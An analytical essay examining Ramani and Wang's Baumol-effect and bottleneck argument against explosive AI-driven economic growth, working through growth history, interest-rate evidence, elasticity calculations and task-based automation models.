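# Arjun Ramani's Baumol effect and bottleneck argument against explosive AI growth

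## What the essay claims and the growth record it starts from

Arjun Ramani argues against the expectation that artificial intelligence will make economic growth explode. His bottleneck argument is that an economy consists of many kinds of work that depend on one another. If AI speeds up only some of them, the slow work takes a growing share of spending and holds back overall growth. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s, and it is now called the Baumol effect. Ramani set out the argument with Zhengdong Wang in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay that the online magazine The Gradient published in June 2023. Ramani was then global business and economics correspondent at The Economist, and Wang was a research engineer at Google DeepMind. Ramani has since gone to MIT for a PhD in economics and studies technological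 change and innovation, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Arjun Ramani*.

Ramani and Wang acknowledge that most of their ideas come from other people, and they describe their contribution as combining those ideas into a single case. Besides economics, the case covers technical hurdles, such as robotics and training data, and social ones, such as regulation. The economics is the most important part because it explains why a few unsolved problems should matter so much.

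Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Real GDP per person, the usual measure of living standards, is GDP adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. Productivity is output per unit of input. For example, a barber who goes from two haircuts an hour to three has become 50 percent more productive.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers replace one good with another. It is the percentage by which they shift their mix of two goods when the relative price changes by one percent. If coffee becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to tea, and drinkers cut their coffee by 20 percent relative to tea, the elasticity is two and coffee's share of their spending falls. Households might cut back on plumbers by only 2 percent relative to pipes when plumbers become 10 percent more expensive relative to pipes. The elasticity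 is then 0.2, and plumbers' share of spending rises. Goods with an elasticity below one are complements, and whichever becomes relatively more expensive takes up a larger share of the budget.

### The argument in five steps

1. In the frontier economy, the one with the most advanced technology and the highest income, trend growth of GDP per person has never exceeded three percent a year.
2. AI will greatly improve some kinds of work and leave others much as they were.
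3. The work it leaves alone is essential, and what AI makes cheap is a poor replacement for it, as a think-piece is for a building.
4. Research has the same structure: a new idea needs several steps that depend on one another, and the slowest sets the pace.
5. Therefore only the automation of nearly all essential work, in production and in research, would bring explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising.

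Ramani and Wang treat the three percent figure as a starting expectation: "Only strong evidence should cause us to expect something hugely different." Steps two to four describe the mechanism that they argue would limit growth, and a reader who rejects the growth record would still need to answer those steps.

If anything, the word "nearly" makes the conclusion too weak. One reader objected that AI feedback was already replacing much of the human feedback used to train language models. Ramani and Wang replied that the important step is "going from one to zero, not n to one". A process that still needs one person runs at that person's speed, however many others machines have replaced.

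The essay does not rule out a growth singularity, and its authors accept that the missing breakthroughs might come tomorrow. They think AI can raise productivity and change habits as the internet did, and they call an AI that ends up like the steam engine "an important and exciting outcome". They dispute the further claim that AI will affect growth in a way no earlier invention did.

### Is three percent a ceiling?

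The first step draws on Robert Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), which joins British data up to 1906 to American data from then on. Gordon gives income levels, and the growth rates below are compound rates calculated from them.

| Period | Frontier | GDP per person, 2005 dollars | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300–1800 | UK | 1,150 to 3,450 | 0.2% |
| 1800–1906 | UK | 3,450 to 6,350 | 0.6% |
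| 1906–1929 | US | 6,350 to 8,000 | 1.0% |
| 1929–1957 | US | 8,000 to 16,000 | 2.5% |
| 1957–1988 | US | 16,000 to 32,000 | 2.3% |
| 1988–2007 | US | 32,000 to 44,800 | 1.8% |

The claim is historically accurate. It concerns growth trends at the frontier, so it isn't contradicted by a single boom year above three percent or by China, whose economy grew by about 9.5 percent a year for four decades by catching up. The long-run American average has also been steady, at 2.1 percent a year from 1890 to 2007 (Gordon 2015).

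But the same table also supports the objection. Growth rose more than tenfold between the first row and the fourth. An economist in 1700 with four centuries of data could have set a ceiling well under one percent, which later growth exceeded.

Tom Davidson (2021) developed this objection in full in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He asked whether gross world product, the GDP of the whole world, might grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. In the data he used, world growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. A simple curve through those points reaches infinity in 2047, but Davidson did not trust that extrapolation.

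His explanation relies on inputs that an economy can make more of by investing its output. If K is the total of these inputs, output is K^α, and a fixed share s of output goes into making more K, then K grows at the rate s·K^(α−1). As K increases, this growth rate falls if α is below one, stays constant if α equals one, and rises if α is above one.

Ideas raise α because any number of factories can use the same design at once. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and improving the designs as well more than doubles it. For most of history labour was also part of K, since more food meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. Around 1880, families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. AI that could replace workers would put labour back into K, and on this account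 growth would start accelerating again.

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. He based this on a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows if it does. He acknowledges that the evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Ancient output figures are very uncertain, and many economic historians see a single jump around the industrial revolution rather than a long acceleration. In the survey of growth experts he cites, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that average growth per person to 2100 would stay below 5 percent, though nobody had prompted them to consider AI.

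Ramani and Wang refer readers to the discussion between Davidson and the economist Benjamin Jones, which they call "probably the best countercase" to their own arguments. Davidson makes that countercase, while Jones supports the bottleneck argument in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* Jones also wrote, with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, the paper that the essay relies on for its step about research.

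Jones accepted that growth had accelerated but denied that this makes 30 percent plausible. The tenfold ratio depends on the starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, the later rise was a hundredfold; if it was zero, the ratio is infinite and would justify any forecast. In his view, history robustly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. He also argued that 30 percent growth for 25 years would make people roughly 1,000 times richer by his rounding (exact compounding gives about 700), whereas average American income today is only about 100 times the starvation threshold. Airlines, pilots and all other owners of the old equipment and skills would fight to keep them valuable.

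In his reply to Jones, Davidson imagined two economists in 1600. One argues that 3 percent growth is conceivable because growth has already risen tenfold. The other, reasoning as Jones does, answers that growth has risen by only 0.3 percentage points and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd. The second economist turns out to be wrong. Davidson later relied less on the tenfold ratio, and Jones granted that 30 percent growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained 30 percent growth.

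The three percent figure accurately describes past growth, but it is weak evidence of a limit on future growth. Jones's point about ratios counts against Davidson's forecast of 30 percent, but it doesn't show that growth will stay below three percent. Jones sees good precedent for a rise of another three percentage points, which would bring growth at the frontier to about six percent. That would refute the essay's baseline, even if Jones is right about Davidson's forecast.

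The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than about the forecast. Davidson reports that in the task-based model of Aghion and his co-authors, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and lasting acceleration requires either full automation or a constant stream of newly automated tasks. So the disagreement is about how much work AI will eventually take over and how large the temporary boost could be along the way.

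### Judging AI by its effect on GDP

Ramani and Wang define transformative AI as AI that raises economic growth per person above three percent a year and makes it accelerate. They think it is riskier to define it as AI that matches people at all economically valuable tasks, because any fixed list of tasks may omit some that are needed for real-world impact. Productivity growth avoids this problem because it reflects useful work even if nobody predicted what that work would be.

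However, GDP can miss large changes. Jones makes this point as part of his case for bottlenecks, arguing that great technologies "tend to become rounding errors in GDP". In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent because its products became so cheap.

Gordon finds that measured growth was oddly slow from 1906 to 1928, when electricity, cars and running water were spreading through American cities, and he suspects it was measured wrongly. He considers running water and indoor plumbing the most important event in the liberation of women, who had previously hauled tons of water by hand each year. If growth statistics could omit that benefit, they could also omit much of what AI does.

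This leaves the argument about growth intact but limits what it implies. The essay infers that AI's most pressing harms are ordinary ones, such as bias and misuse, because a catastrophic AI would have to overcome the same obstacles as an economic transformation. That inference is doubtful. Raising growth in GDP per person above three percent requires improving housing, healthcare and transport together, but an AI might need only a few capabilities to do great damage, even if it couldn't build houses.

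### What interest rates show

The essay's last piece of evidence comes from bond markets. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish had argued in a post earlier in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. They later turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect to be dead also have little reason to save. In its simplest form the relation is

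r = δ + p + γg,

where r is the real rate, δ is impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth of consumption per person, and γ, often set at about two, captures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Investors who raised their growth forecast from 2 to 10 percent would demand 16 points more. Rates over 30 and 50 years were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. "Markets agree", wrote Ramani and Wang.

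Real interest rates are no longer low. The American 30-year real rate fell to −0.44 percent in November 2021, compared with a long-run mean of 1.14 percent, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). In August 2026 the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

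Investors' expectations about AI have probably changed only a little. If the whole climb from the 2021 low reflected hopes of growth, the formula with γ at two would imply about 1.7 extra points of growth a year, enough to cross the three percent line but far short of an explosion. And much of the climb has other causes. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that investors blame heavy borrowing: Alphabet, Amazon and companies like them had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025, while governments ran large deficits. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and most of that fifth to growth expectations rather than debt, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

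A more direct test is how yields move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025; a 2025 version covered 17 releases. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for general AI closer. Under the simple theory, good news about growth should raise yields instead. Taken literally, the results imply that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points.

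Falling yields have other possible explanations. AI's gains may go to wealthy households that save heavily and buy safe bonds, or good news about AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Howard Kung and James Paron, among others, argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields can fall without any loss of faith in growth. The follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), further complicates the interpretation because it finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download.

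Others have extended or criticised the original formula. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled households competing for wealth that will determine their share of future AI labour, and found that one-year interest rates could reach 10 to 16 percent before transformative AI exists. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that the formula treats economic growth as a single number, when growth "is not really one thing".

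Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, though their data cannot settle which kind of transformation investors expect. Because even the direction of the effect of expected AI progress on interest rates is disputed, the low rates of 2023 supported the essay less than "Markets agree" suggests, and the high rates of 2026 are weak evidence against it.

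## The Baumol effect: why a large gain in one sector can add little to the whole

The Baumol effect goes back to a study of why theatres and orchestras kept running short of money, which the Princeton economists William Baumol and William Bowen published as a book in 1966. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes the book's best-known example. A 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four players, or three hours of labour, and nobody has found a way to perform it with much less, while the labour needed to make a car has kept falling. If musicians' pay is to keep up with car workers' pay, concerts have to become more expensive relative to cars.

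Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model with two sectors. Output per hour never changes in the slow sector and grows at a constant rate r in the fast one. Labour is the only cost, and wages in both sectors rise with productivity in the fast one. After t years, an hour of work costs e^(rt) times as much. An hour in the fast sector also produces e^(rt) times as much, so the cost of each unit stays the same. An hour in the slow sector produces no more than before, so the cost of each unit rises without limit.

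What happens next depends on the buyers. If they respond strongly to price, they buy less from the slow sector, which may shrink to a luxury trade or disappear. Baumol's examples were stately houses, fine pottery and made-to-measure clothes. But if people keep buying the two goods in the same proportions, workers have to keep moving into the slow sector, and total output grows at the rate

r / (1 + K·e^(rt)),

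where K is the initial ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. With r at 2 percent and an even split at the start, growth begins at 1 percent a year, falls to 0.24 percent after a century and tends towards zero. The fast sector improves as quickly as ever, but hardly anyone works there any more.

Baumol expected demand for higher education and retailing to hold up as they became more expensive, while fine restaurants and theatres would lose customers. So even in the original paper, uneven progress stops growth only if buyers don't switch away from the services that become more expensive.

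### Working through the hundredfold example

Ramani and Wang imagine an economy with two sectors, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but construction no faster, they suggest the economy may only double. They don't show how they got this figure, though they note in a footnote that the numbers depend on price and income elasticities.

The calculation that follows is not theirs. It assumes that labour is the only input, that workers can move freely between the sectors, that the elasticity of substitution σ is constant, and that getting richer doesn't by itself change the mix of things people want. Suppose AI makes one sector A times as productive, and that people previously spent a share s of their money there. Total output then rises by the factor

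[s·A^(σ−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(σ−1)),

which becomes A^s when σ is exactly one. If half of all spending originally goes to writing, a hundredfold improvement has these effects:

| σ | Output rises | Writing's share of spending afterwards | Limit if writing became infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 times | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 9% | 4 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | none |
| 2 | 50.5 times | 99% | none |

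The first row is easy to check by hand. With σ at zero, people want buildings and think-pieces in fixed proportions whatever they cost. Before AI, half the workers write and half build. Afterwards, about 1 percent of workers can do all the writing. The whole gain comes from the other writers moving into construction, which lets the economy produce nearly twice as many buildings and think-pieces.

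The essay's doubling therefore requires people to be almost completely unwilling to swap one good for the other. Under the milder assumption that workers can't change sectors, so writers stay in writing, an elasticity of 0.5 also gives 1.98. That makes a doubling more plausible in the first years after a breakthrough than in the long run, when people have had time to retrain.

For any σ below one, the limit in the last column is

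(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The bottleneck argument in its simplest form is that construction caps total output however fast writing becomes. But the elasticity has to be well below one for the cap to matter much, because at σ = 0.9 the cap is 1,024 times the original output. The share s matters just as much. If AI improved 90 percent of the economy instead of half, the cap at σ = 0.5 would be 100 times the original output instead of four times.

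Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, observes that another doubling of farm productivity would barely raise GDP. If farming takes 2 percent of spending, the formula implies that the doubling adds about 1 percent to output.

The cap limits how large output can get but not how quickly it gets there. An economy that doubled over ten years would grow by about 7 percent a year and then slow down again. This one-time rise in output, called a level effect, wouldn't count as transformative AI in Ramani and Wang's sense, but people living through it probably wouldn't find the distinction very important.

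Computer scientists know the σ = 0 case as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in the same year as Baumol's paper. If half of a program has to run one step at a time, extra processors can make it at most twice as fast. The essay's footnote calls this Gustafson's law, which is the best-known reply to Amdahl. John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger computers run bigger problems. If they keep the running time fixed and expand the part that can run in parallel, 100 processors do 50.5 times as much work, the same figure as in the last row of the table. The mix-up doesn't affect the essay's reasoning, but the contrast between the two laws shows that the size of the gain depends on whether people shift towards what has become easier to produce.

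### When machines take over almost every task

In the two-sector example AI makes workers faster. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model it as machines replacing workers, one task after another. GDP combines a very large number of tasks with an elasticity σ below one. Machines do a share β of the tasks and workers do the rest. With K machines and L workers, the income of capital divided by the income of labour is

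(β/(1−β))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

(The printed chapter gives the wrong sign for the second exponent, which it calls ρ. Chad Jones's corrected copy makes it negative, as σ below one requires.)

In this expression, automating more tasks raises β, which increases machines' share of income. But as machines accumulate, K/L rises, which lowers their share because the exponent is negative. People use more machine-made output, but its price falls so much that they spend a smaller part of their income on it.

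Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so automation approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. GDP growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off at around one third. Workers still earn about two thirds of income, though they do only a tiny fraction of the tasks. Growth continues because the same number of people work on ever fewer tasks, which keeps increasing the labour available for each one. The limit on capital's share is K/Y, the ratio of capital to yearly output, raised to the same negative exponent. If capital is worth three years of output and the elasticity is 0.5, the limit is exactly one third.

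This is probably the most surprising result in the literature behind the essay. It shows that growth statistics can look quite ordinary even when nearly everything is automated. The result is also fragile in ways that matter for AI. The three economists point out in a footnote that if automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share of income can rise to one. Machines are then the scarce input, and growth depends on how quickly the economy can build more of them.

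The steady result also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. In a second simulation, technology improves by 2 percent a year in addition to automation, which proceeds at the pace that keeps capital's share constant, and growth accelerates for 150 years. So complementary tasks slow growth in this model but don't hold it to its past rate. The outcome depends on the pace of automation, and according to the chapter, economists don't yet know enough to say what determines that pace.

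### How hard is it to replace the slow sectors?

Ramani and Wang rely on Helland and Tabarrok's *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019) for evidence on the slow sectors. Between 1950 and 2016, inflation-adjusted prices in America rose almost sixfold for higher education and more than threefold for healthcare, while home appliance prices fell to about a seventh of their 1950 level. The price of new cars halved while the price of car repair rose 75 percent, a useful comparison because both involve the same product and differ mainly in how much labour they need.

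Helland and Tabarrok also compared 139 industries from 1987 to 2016. Prices rose most where productivity had grown least, especially in industries that employ many graduates. Growth in regulation had little relation to prices. Market concentration had a weak relation, which disappeared when they excluded tobacco and petroleum. These are correlations, but they fit Baumol's account better than the common explanations of regulation and monopoly.

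However, price changes can't establish that σ is below one, because in Baumol's model the slow sector becomes relatively more expensive at any elasticity. The relevant evidence is that people kept buying services as they became more expensive. Services grew from about 60 percent of the American economy in 1950 to about 80 percent in 2018, and the country has more teachers per student and more doctors per person than it used to.

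A rival explanation is that richer people want more healthcare. Robert Hall and Chad Jones have argued that health spending should take a growing share of income for this reason. Helland and Tabarrok reply that this would explain more treatment but not decades of rising prices. They also cite a study of American oil booms, in which health spending rose less than proportionally with local income. Income therefore probably isn't the main driver, though this evidence doesn't establish a value for σ.

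Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* accepts the facts but argues that government amplifies the Baumol effect, since public money keeps up demand for schooling and medicine that paying customers might have cut. If so, part of the apparent complementarity results from policy. Construction, the slow sector in Ramani and Wang's example, also doesn't illustrate the effect very well. Helland and Tabarrok report that the cost of building homes has risen only about 40 percent since 1950, and they attribute the enormous cost of subways in New York to labour contracts and legal vetoes.

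The measured drag on growth has also been modest so far. Helland and Tabarrok cite the economist Dietz Vollrath's calculation that the shift towards slower industries reduced American productivity growth from 0.5 to 0.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2015.

Ramani and Wang also say that a study of American industry, *Bottlenecks* by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), "confirms" that uneven innovation has slowed growth. Its mechanism differs from Baumol's, in which spending and workers shift towards slow sectors. In *Bottlenecks*, an industry struggles to innovate unless several of its inputs improve together. For example, better engine software didn't produce a mass-market electric car until batteries had improved as well.

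Acemoglu and colleagues studied how unevenly total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined, grew among the suppliers of 462 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. Doubling the variance in suppliers' productivity growth was associated with about 0.9 percentage points slower productivity growth in the industry itself. They calculate that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–87 level. Patents showed a similar pattern, which suggests that prices alone don't explain the result.

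The word "confirms" is too strong. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, found that the study's main dataset differs greatly from other productivity data. When they repeated the analysis with better but less detailed data, uneven innovation appeared, if anything, to be good for growth. They consider the thesis an intriguing conjecture.

If the thesis is correct, it also has an optimistic implication that the essay leaves out. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the researchers' "strong—perhaps even rash" prediction that productivity will take off rapidly once the lagging industries catch up. An AI that fixed one of those industries could release gains now held back in other industries.

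The most direct estimates of an elasticity are for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026) collect several in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Gechert and colleagues survey the literature and argue for a mean of 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper bounds for the elasticity between tasks, because when machines become cheaper, firms also give them tasks that workers used to do, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their own work.

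With elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7 in the two-sector formula, the same hundredfold gain in half the economy multiplies total output by 2.5 and 4.8. Both are more than the essay's doubling but far less than a hundredfold. These figures are only a rough guide, because the elasticity between machines and workers may differ from the one between think-pieces and buildings.

Computers are a test case closer to AI. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share of income would have risen sharply. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses use vastly more computing but pay a smaller share of their income for it, as we would expect if σ is below one. I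 think this is the best single piece of evidence for the essay's premise.

 The figures come from a 2024 release, however, so they miss the data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026.

### Recordings and the string quartet

One objection to the quartet example is that most people now listen to recordings. Baumol conceded this in 1967, writing that the mass media had created "close substitutes for live performance" with spectacular gains in productivity. Coey (2025) builds on this concession, arguing that elasticities can change. When one sector becomes far more productive than another, people can make a lot of money by finding ways to substitute its cheap output for the other's expensive output. Coey grants that code can't replace a house, but argues that substitution may be possible in more sectors than people expect.

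Helland and Tabarrok answer that a recording is not the same as a concert, since people pay around $100 for a ticket when the same piece costs $10 or nothing as a file. They also insist that, although listeners may have found a substitute, the quartet itself still needs four players for the full length of the piece. Machines have replaced the people who washed dishes and mowed lawns, but massage chairs have not yet replaced masseurs, and machines have mostly not replaced workers in medicine, teaching and policing.

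The reply is right about quartets, but they are still a poor example of slow growth. By Helland and Tabarrok's figures, a quartet performance cost 23 times as much in 2010 as in 1826. This did not visibly harm the economy, because listeners had alternatives and live chamber music takes up very little of anyone's budget. Health and education slow growth because people have kept buying them in large quantities. The bottleneck argument therefore depends much less on whether AI can produce a perfect substitute for every human service than on whether it can produce a decent one for the few services that account for most spending.

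Even the slow services can become somewhat more productive. Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold* notes that Mozart needed six days to travel from Vienna to Frankfurt for a performance in 1790, a trip that now takes six hours. Helland and Tabarrok describe a computer-based mathematics classroom at Virginia Tech where four instructors handle 8,000 students a year and pass rates have risen.

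Coey also objects that people can become far better off while measured growth stays slow, as Benjamin Jones's example of cheap corn suggests. In the two-sector example with σ at 0.5, the size of the gain depends on the prices used to measure it. The economy ends up with 18 times as many think-pieces and 1.8 times as many buildings. Output rises tenfold at the old prices but only doubles at the new ones. The 3.3 in the table lies between these figures and is the one that reflects what buyers want. Statisticians update the prices used in American GDP every year, so the official figure would be close to 3.3 if the change were gradual.

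Ramani and Wang's doubling could therefore occur in an economy with an extraordinary abundance of everything AI can make. Helland and Tabarrok expect AI to weaken the Baumol effect, though their book supplies much of the essay's evidence for it. They argue that a service becomes more productive when it is tied to a fast-improving technology, and their main examples are online teaching and AI that reads medical scans.

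## Automating research: why most tasks may not be enough

Writing think-pieces faster raises output once. Faster research could matter far more, because a good idea raises productivity wherever people apply it, and some ideas speed up the search for others. The fourth step of Ramani and Wang's argument is that research has bottlenecks too. In The Gradient, they imagine a science with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. AI can take over the summaries, but a person must still finish the pipetting before anyone can write the next paper.

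They borrow the general claim from the economist Matt Clancy. In *What if we could automate invention*, Clancy compares modern research to a class project in which nobody can leave until every student has finished. He concludes that if people can't automate all of invention, they get "no acceleration at all". Clancy also discussed bottlenecks in an Asterisk Magazine debate with Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who takes explosive growth more seriously.

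### From one automated step to all of them

Whether Clancy is right depends on how automation unfolds. Aghion and colleagues work through the possibilities with an idea production function, an equation that turns research effort and existing knowledge into new knowledge:

new ideas per year = R · A^φ.

A is the stock of ideas, R is research effort, and φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Past discoveries make further ones easier if φ is above zero, but if it is below zero, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. R combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution σ below one, so every task is essential.

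Suppose machines permanently take over a share β of research tasks and people do the rest. If machines are plentiful, people become the scarce input, and the flow of ideas rises by a factor of at most (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)), the same limit as in production. The table shows the increase when machines go from doing none of the tasks to doing 90 percent of them.

| σ | Researchers all move to the remaining tasks | Researchers can't change tasks |
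|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | no rise |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |

The first row is the pipetting example with more steps. A laboratory that automates nine of its ten steps, all but pipetting, produces ten times as much if all the staff from those nine move to pipetting. If none of them can pipette, it produces no more than before.

This is a level effect, meaning that growth jumps and then fades. The chapter doesn't estimate the size of the jump, but the equation can be used to work out an example. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year, φ is −2, and research effort grows just fast enough to sustain that pace. If the flow of ideas suddenly rises tenfold, technology improves by about 65 percent over the next ten years instead of 10 percent. Growth then falls back towards 1 percent, and technology ends up a little more than twice as advanced as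 it would otherwise have been. Clancy is right about the long run, but technology would improve by about 5 percent a year on average for a decade, which most people would call an acceleration.

The long-run result changes if automation keeps spreading. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year, researchers crowd onto ever fewer tasks, as workers did in the production model. Ideas then grow in the long run at the rate

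(θ/(1−σ) + n) / (1−φ),

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With σ at 0.3 and φ at −2, automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year adds almost 1 percentage point to growth, and automating 10 percent adds almost 5. Machines have to stay plentiful for this to work. Their number per researcher must grow by more than about 3 percent a year in the slower case and 14 percent in the faster one.

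Clancy's claim therefore holds for a fixed share of tasks and fails for a rising one.

With full automation, machines replace R. More output pays for more machines, which find more ideas, which raise output again. Aghion and colleagues show that output then becomes infinite at a finite date, even if people still produce all the goods, but only if φ is above zero. Infinite output is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy. They also warn that φ may well be negative. AI might absorb far more existing knowledge than a human researcher can, but if the easy discoveries have been fished out, "it would not change what is in the pond".

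Partial automation can be enough if σ is exactly one. Let β₁ be the share of production tasks that machines do, β₂ their share of research tasks, and η the percentage by which output rises when A rises by one percent. Growth explodes if

η·β₂ > (1−β₁)·(1−φ).

In the chapter's example, β₁, β₂ and φ are all one half, and any η above one half produces an explosion. With a less favourable φ of −2 and η at one, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both production and research for an explosion to occur. Even if they did all the research, they would need to do more than two thirds of the production tasks. This case also assumes an elasticity of one, which is generous because most estimates are lower.

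The published proof of this condition contains a mistake, which the economist Phil Trammell found and corrected. Chad Jones's annotated copy also links to what he calls an "elegant proof" by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, though economic theory, unlike some research, requires no lab work.

### How fast automation has spread

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the share of tasks automated in the American economy since 1950. The figures below come from their draft of 29 March 2026, where they warn that "the numbers may change". They had already lowered their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people, from at least 5 percentage points a year in February to 3 points in March. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti issued a further version on 23 November, so the exact figures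 matter less than the general pattern.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm can use a machine or a worker for each task and chooses whichever is cheaper. To find out when firms had switched to machines, they asked OpenAI's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated they were in each decade. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combined the counts with official data on output, capital and labour, and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour.

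A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

They then imagined that machines had improved just as quickly, but that firms could never use them for a task they hadn't automated by 1950. In this scenario, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears. This supports Clancy's point about a fixed share of tasks, because even rapidly improving machines add little when they are confined to the same work. But the point is a poor guide to the future, because in practice the share of automated tasks kept rising.

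The 87 percent figure falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3. It also depends heavily on Deep Research's estimates of what machines were doing decades ago. If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, machines' advantage over people falls to 0.1 points a year, which leaves little support for the finding.

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work that people could do remotely, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only 18 percent. But this calculation assumes that everyone else's work stays the same and that displaced workers don't take other jobs. If all the freed labour and machinery could move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling formula would give a rise of 78 percent. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about whether former analysts can become electricians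 or nurses, and how long that would take.

### Two simulations of the future

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation spreads through both production and research. More output pays for more research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks.

In the simulation based on private business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti ran this simulation with every task eventually automated, with 3 percent of tasks permanently left to people, and with a share in between. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so whether machines can ever do the last tasks, which is important in Clancy's argument, makes almost no difference over that period.

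The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, well above the economy's usual rate. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, find that American productivity growth has stayed close to its historical average since late 2022 despite the surge in AI investment. They add that this is consistent with a delay while firms retrain workers and reorganise, so it doesn't rule out faster growth later.

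Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. Whether growth explodes depends mainly on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the threshold is about 1.75 percent of those tasks a year, and they estimate the rate for private business at 1.7 percent. The model therefore gives little reason to think an explosion is impossible, but much better reason to think it would take decades, since it takes about 40 years even in the computer-industry simulation.

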